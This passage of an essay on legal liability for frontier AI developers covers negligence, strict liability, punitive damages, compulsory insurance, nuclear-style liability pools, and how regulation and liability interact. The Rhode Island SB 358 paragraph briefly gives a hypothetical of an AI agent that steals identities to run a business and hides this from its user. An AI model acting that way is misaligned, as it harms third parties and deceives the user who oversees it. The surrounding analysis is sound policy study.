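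The developer with $500 million, for example, would leave $1.5 billion unpaid after a $2 billion accident. At a 5 percent yearly chance, that is $75 million a year of expected harm that it ignores. Suppose smaller accidents with the same cause are ten times as common, with a yearly chance of 50 percent without the precaution and 10 percent with it. If a court adds $150 million in punitive damages to each small accident, the developer expects to pay an extra $75 million a year without the precaution and $15 million with it. Its total cost under strict liability becomes $100 million without the precaution and $70 million with it, the same as if it could pay for the whole $2 billion accident.

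Courts could charge AI developers for the risk of a catastrophe by adding it to the damages they pay for smaller accidents. This works only if smaller accidents come first and the same precautions prevent both. If a model caused no accidents before a catastrophe, courts would have no chance to charge for the risk. Judges would also have to estimate how many small accidents to expect for each large one, and nobody has good data on that.

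American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the actual damages would be constitutional. A $150 million award for a near-disaster that caused $1 million of injury would far exceed that ratio. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that decision is older, and it concerned deliberate wrongdoing. A legislature could avoid some of this problem by making the extra sum a civil penalty that grew with the size of the risk.

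### Compulsory insurance

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might do has little reason to insure against it. If a developer with $500 million bought cover for $2 billion in possible harm, three-quarters of its premium would go toward losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Congress or a state could require the insurance, as states already do for drivers.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what the insurer can see. Suppose the developer must insure the $1.5 billion it can't pay, at a fair price and under strict liability. An insurer that can check for the precaution charges $15 million a year if the developer has taken it and $75 million if it has not. Including the cost of the precaution and the expected loss on the $500 million the developer still has at stake, its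 total annual cost is $70 million with the precaution and $100 million without, so the insurance restores the incentive to take it.

If the insurer can't check whether the developer takes a precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way. The developer then saves nothing on the premium by being careful, so it skips the precaution. A policy that also covered the first $500 million would be worse, because the developer would have nothing of its own at stake. Victims would still be paid, which is a separate reason to require insurance, but the accident would be no less likely.

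The audits and evaluations that developers have proposed could help insurers, provided the auditors examine the containment itself and not just the paperwork. Even then, an insurer would have to estimate the chance that an agent escapes from few past accidents. It might charge far too much or refuse to cover the largest risks.

A legislature can't remove liability and keep the benefit of insurance, because insurers charge for the claims they expect to pay. Weil and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, made this point to the group drafting a report on frontier AI policy for California, after the draft suggested that insurance could make companies bear the costs they impose on others. They replied that a company that expects no lawsuits has no reason to buy insurance, and that if the state forced it to, the premium would not reflect the risk. Compulsory insurance combined with a safe harbor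 could therefore be cheap but do very little to improve safety.

Compulsory insurance can also keep out companies that ought to be in the market. Shavell notes that an activity may do more good than harm even if the person doing it can't afford the premium, and that the best requirement may therefore be to insure for less than the full possible harm. For frontier AI, a legislature could make the required cover depend on what a model can do, so that a small company with a harmless model would need little.

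### The nuclear industry's capped and pooled liability

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies were reluctant to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the worst cases.

Under the act, the operator of a large reactor now buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends at that total, though Congress has promised to consider further help if the money runs out. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the shared fund has never been seriously tested.

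*Catastrophic Liability* treats the liability cap as an exchange in which victims can expect quick payment and operators get a known maximum. The cap could also encourage AI companies to accept certification by a federal body. But the paper also notes that limiting what operators pay does not limit the harm an accident can do. A $500 million cap would give a rich developer the same incentives as a developer with only $500 million, and in the example both would skip the precaution.

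Pooling can also leave a developer with too little reason to take a precaution, even when victims are fully covered. Suppose five developers each carry $500 million of insurance and share any further cost equally. After a $2 billion accident, the insurer pays the first $500 million and each developer pays $300 million. The precaution costs $50 million but would save the developer responsible at most $20 million a year in premiums and $12 million in expected contributions, so that developer would skip it.

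But its four rivals would together save $48 million a year if it took the precaution, so they have a strong reason to write the precaution into the pool's rules and to inspect one another. The nuclear industry did something similar after Three Mile Island, when operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons from accidents.

AI companies might find this harder because OpenAI and Anthropic would be showing their unreleased models to a competitor's inspectors, whereas two nuclear plants in different states barely compete. The pool would also be small, with contributions from only a handful of frontier developers compared with dozens of reactors under Price-Anderson, and one flaw in a widely used method could cause accidents at several developers at once. Reactors also need a federal license before they operate, so anyone who proposes Price-Anderson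 as a model for AI should say whether the proposal includes licensing as well as the liability cap.

### Objections

Courts are slow, so a damages award may arrive many years after the accident, and no award can undo a pandemic. The threat of being sued can still make a company take care in advance, as supporters of liability argue, but delay weakens that threat. If the developer discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, the precaution is no longer worth paying for once damages are more than about seven years away under negligence, or about five under strict liability. Courts can correct for the delay by adding interest from the date of the injury, but not for a disaster so large that no court is left to hear the case or no company is left to pay. For those risks, a power to stop the model beforehand is much more useful.

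The standard of reasonable care is uncertain, so a careful developer might lose a negligence case because a jury misjudges it. Shavell's survey shows that this risk usually makes defendants too careful. Suppose the developer has taken the $50 million precaution but thinks there is still a 30 percent chance that a jury would find it careless. An extra layer of documentation and checks costs $3 million a year and prevents only $1 million of expected harm, but it cuts the chance of a mistaken verdict to 5 percent. The developer saves about $5 million in expected damages, so it adds the extra layer even though society loses a net $2 million.

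This waste is a real cost, though in the example it is much smaller than the $30 million lost each year when nobody takes the main precaution. Strict liability avoids the waste because the court doesn't have to judge the developer's conduct. Weil adds that it also answers the complaint about differing state laws, because if a company pays for the harm it causes whatever precautions it took, there is no list of required precautions to vary from state to state. This is only a partial answer, since states could still differ on damages and on proof of causation.

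Weil and Arnold accept that fear of lawsuits is a serious concern in medicine, where patients are often injured despite good care. They think it is a smaller concern for extreme AI risks, where the event that triggers a lawsuit would be rare and obvious. They would also let developers and their business customers divide liability by contract, but not at the expense of people outside the contract.

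Liability would hurt small developers. A company with $20 million can't pay for a $2 billion accident or buy much insurance against one. Exempting it would still be a mistake if its model were as dangerous as a large company's, though liability it can't pay won't deter it much. If small companies come to train dangerous models, that is a reason to rely more on tests before release. Most small companies build applications on somebody else's model and could do far less harm, so ordinary negligence would rarely expose them to liability on this scale.

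Strict liability for every misuse might well end open-weight releases, because a developer that lets anyone download its model can't watch how people use it or switch it off, and may earn nothing from the users who cause harm. The lost releases would include those that help defenders, as open models helped Hugging Face in July. But the developer chooses to release the weights, and can test beforehand how easily users could remove the safeguards.

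A Rhode Island bill of 2025, SB 358, which Weil helped to design, takes a middle course. It would make the developer liable if an agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Weil gives the example of an agent that is told to start a profitable internet business, steals people's identities and hides this from the user. If somebody downloaded a model to run scams, that person would be liable for them, and the developer would not. It could still be hard for a developer of open weights to find out who had modified the model and how.

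The objection that liability would make companies disclose less, for fear that frank records will become evidence in court, is weaker where the law already requires companies to produce those records. Without records, a careful developer would also find it hard to prove that it had been careful. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that good records can reduce a company's exposure, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough documentation of how an operator manages risk could lower its liability and make insurance easier to get.

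### How rules and liability support each other

Shavell's 1983 model includes a numerical example in which parties could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If the parties are also subject to liability, with $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. The regulator can require less because the more dangerous parties will do more than the minimum to avoid paying damages. But if the parties have only $60,000 in assets and a 50 percent chance of being sued, the best standard is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing to safety.

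For AI, this suggests that lawmakers can keep the general rules fairly modest where victims could identify the developer responsible and the developer could pay for the harm. A short list of containment checks combined with liability may work better than a long list that is out of date within a year. For harms that no company could pay for, the rules have to be strict enough to work without liability.

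Rules can also make liability more effective. In the earlier example, victims recovered 40 percent of the time and the developer skipped the precaution. Suppose the law required prompt incident reports and notice to anyone whose systems an agent had entered, and this raised the recovery rate to 70 percent. The developer's expected damages without the precaution would rise to $70 million. With the precaution, its costs would be $50 million under negligence and $64 million under strict liability. It would therefore take the precaution under either standard, making the test environment safer even though the law required only reporting and notice.

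Published standards also help by giving courts a benchmark for judging a developer's conduct. *Catastrophic Liability* recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk-management framework ask companies to record how they weighed safety against other aims and describe how they deal with problems they find. A jury in the hospital case could then compare the developer's week of skipped checks with a written description of good practice, and wouldn't have to choose between two paid experts. Clearer standards would also reduce the mistaken verdicts that push careful companies into wasteful precautions.

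A standard helps most if compliance with it counts as evidence but does not settle the case. A developer might meet every item on a published list and still know of a flaw that nobody anticipated when the list was written. If compliance gave it immunity, it would have no financial reason to fix the flaw. Weil and Arnold made this argument against safe harbors, which grant such immunity, in their comments to California. They added that granting one in return for transparency and outside evaluation would be historically unusual, because those requirements are light.

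Weil and Arnold also doubt that transparency is enough by itself, and compare AI with climate change. People have known for decades what burning fossil fuels does, but that knowledge did not make companies pay for the damage, whereas a carbon price would have. The closest equivalent for AI would be a tax on risk. One advantage of such a tax, according to Shavell's survey, is that a company that couldn't pay for a disaster can often afford a yearly charge equal to the expected harm. But Weil and Arnold think an AI risk tax is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance, which leaves liability as the nearest substitute.

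The nuclear industry has long been subject to both strict federal safety rules and state lawsuits. A jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages against Kerr-McGee over the plutonium contamination of Karen Silkwood, a worker at a nuclear fuel plant. The company argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so a state could not punish it for unsafe conduct. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal regulation did not preempt the award.
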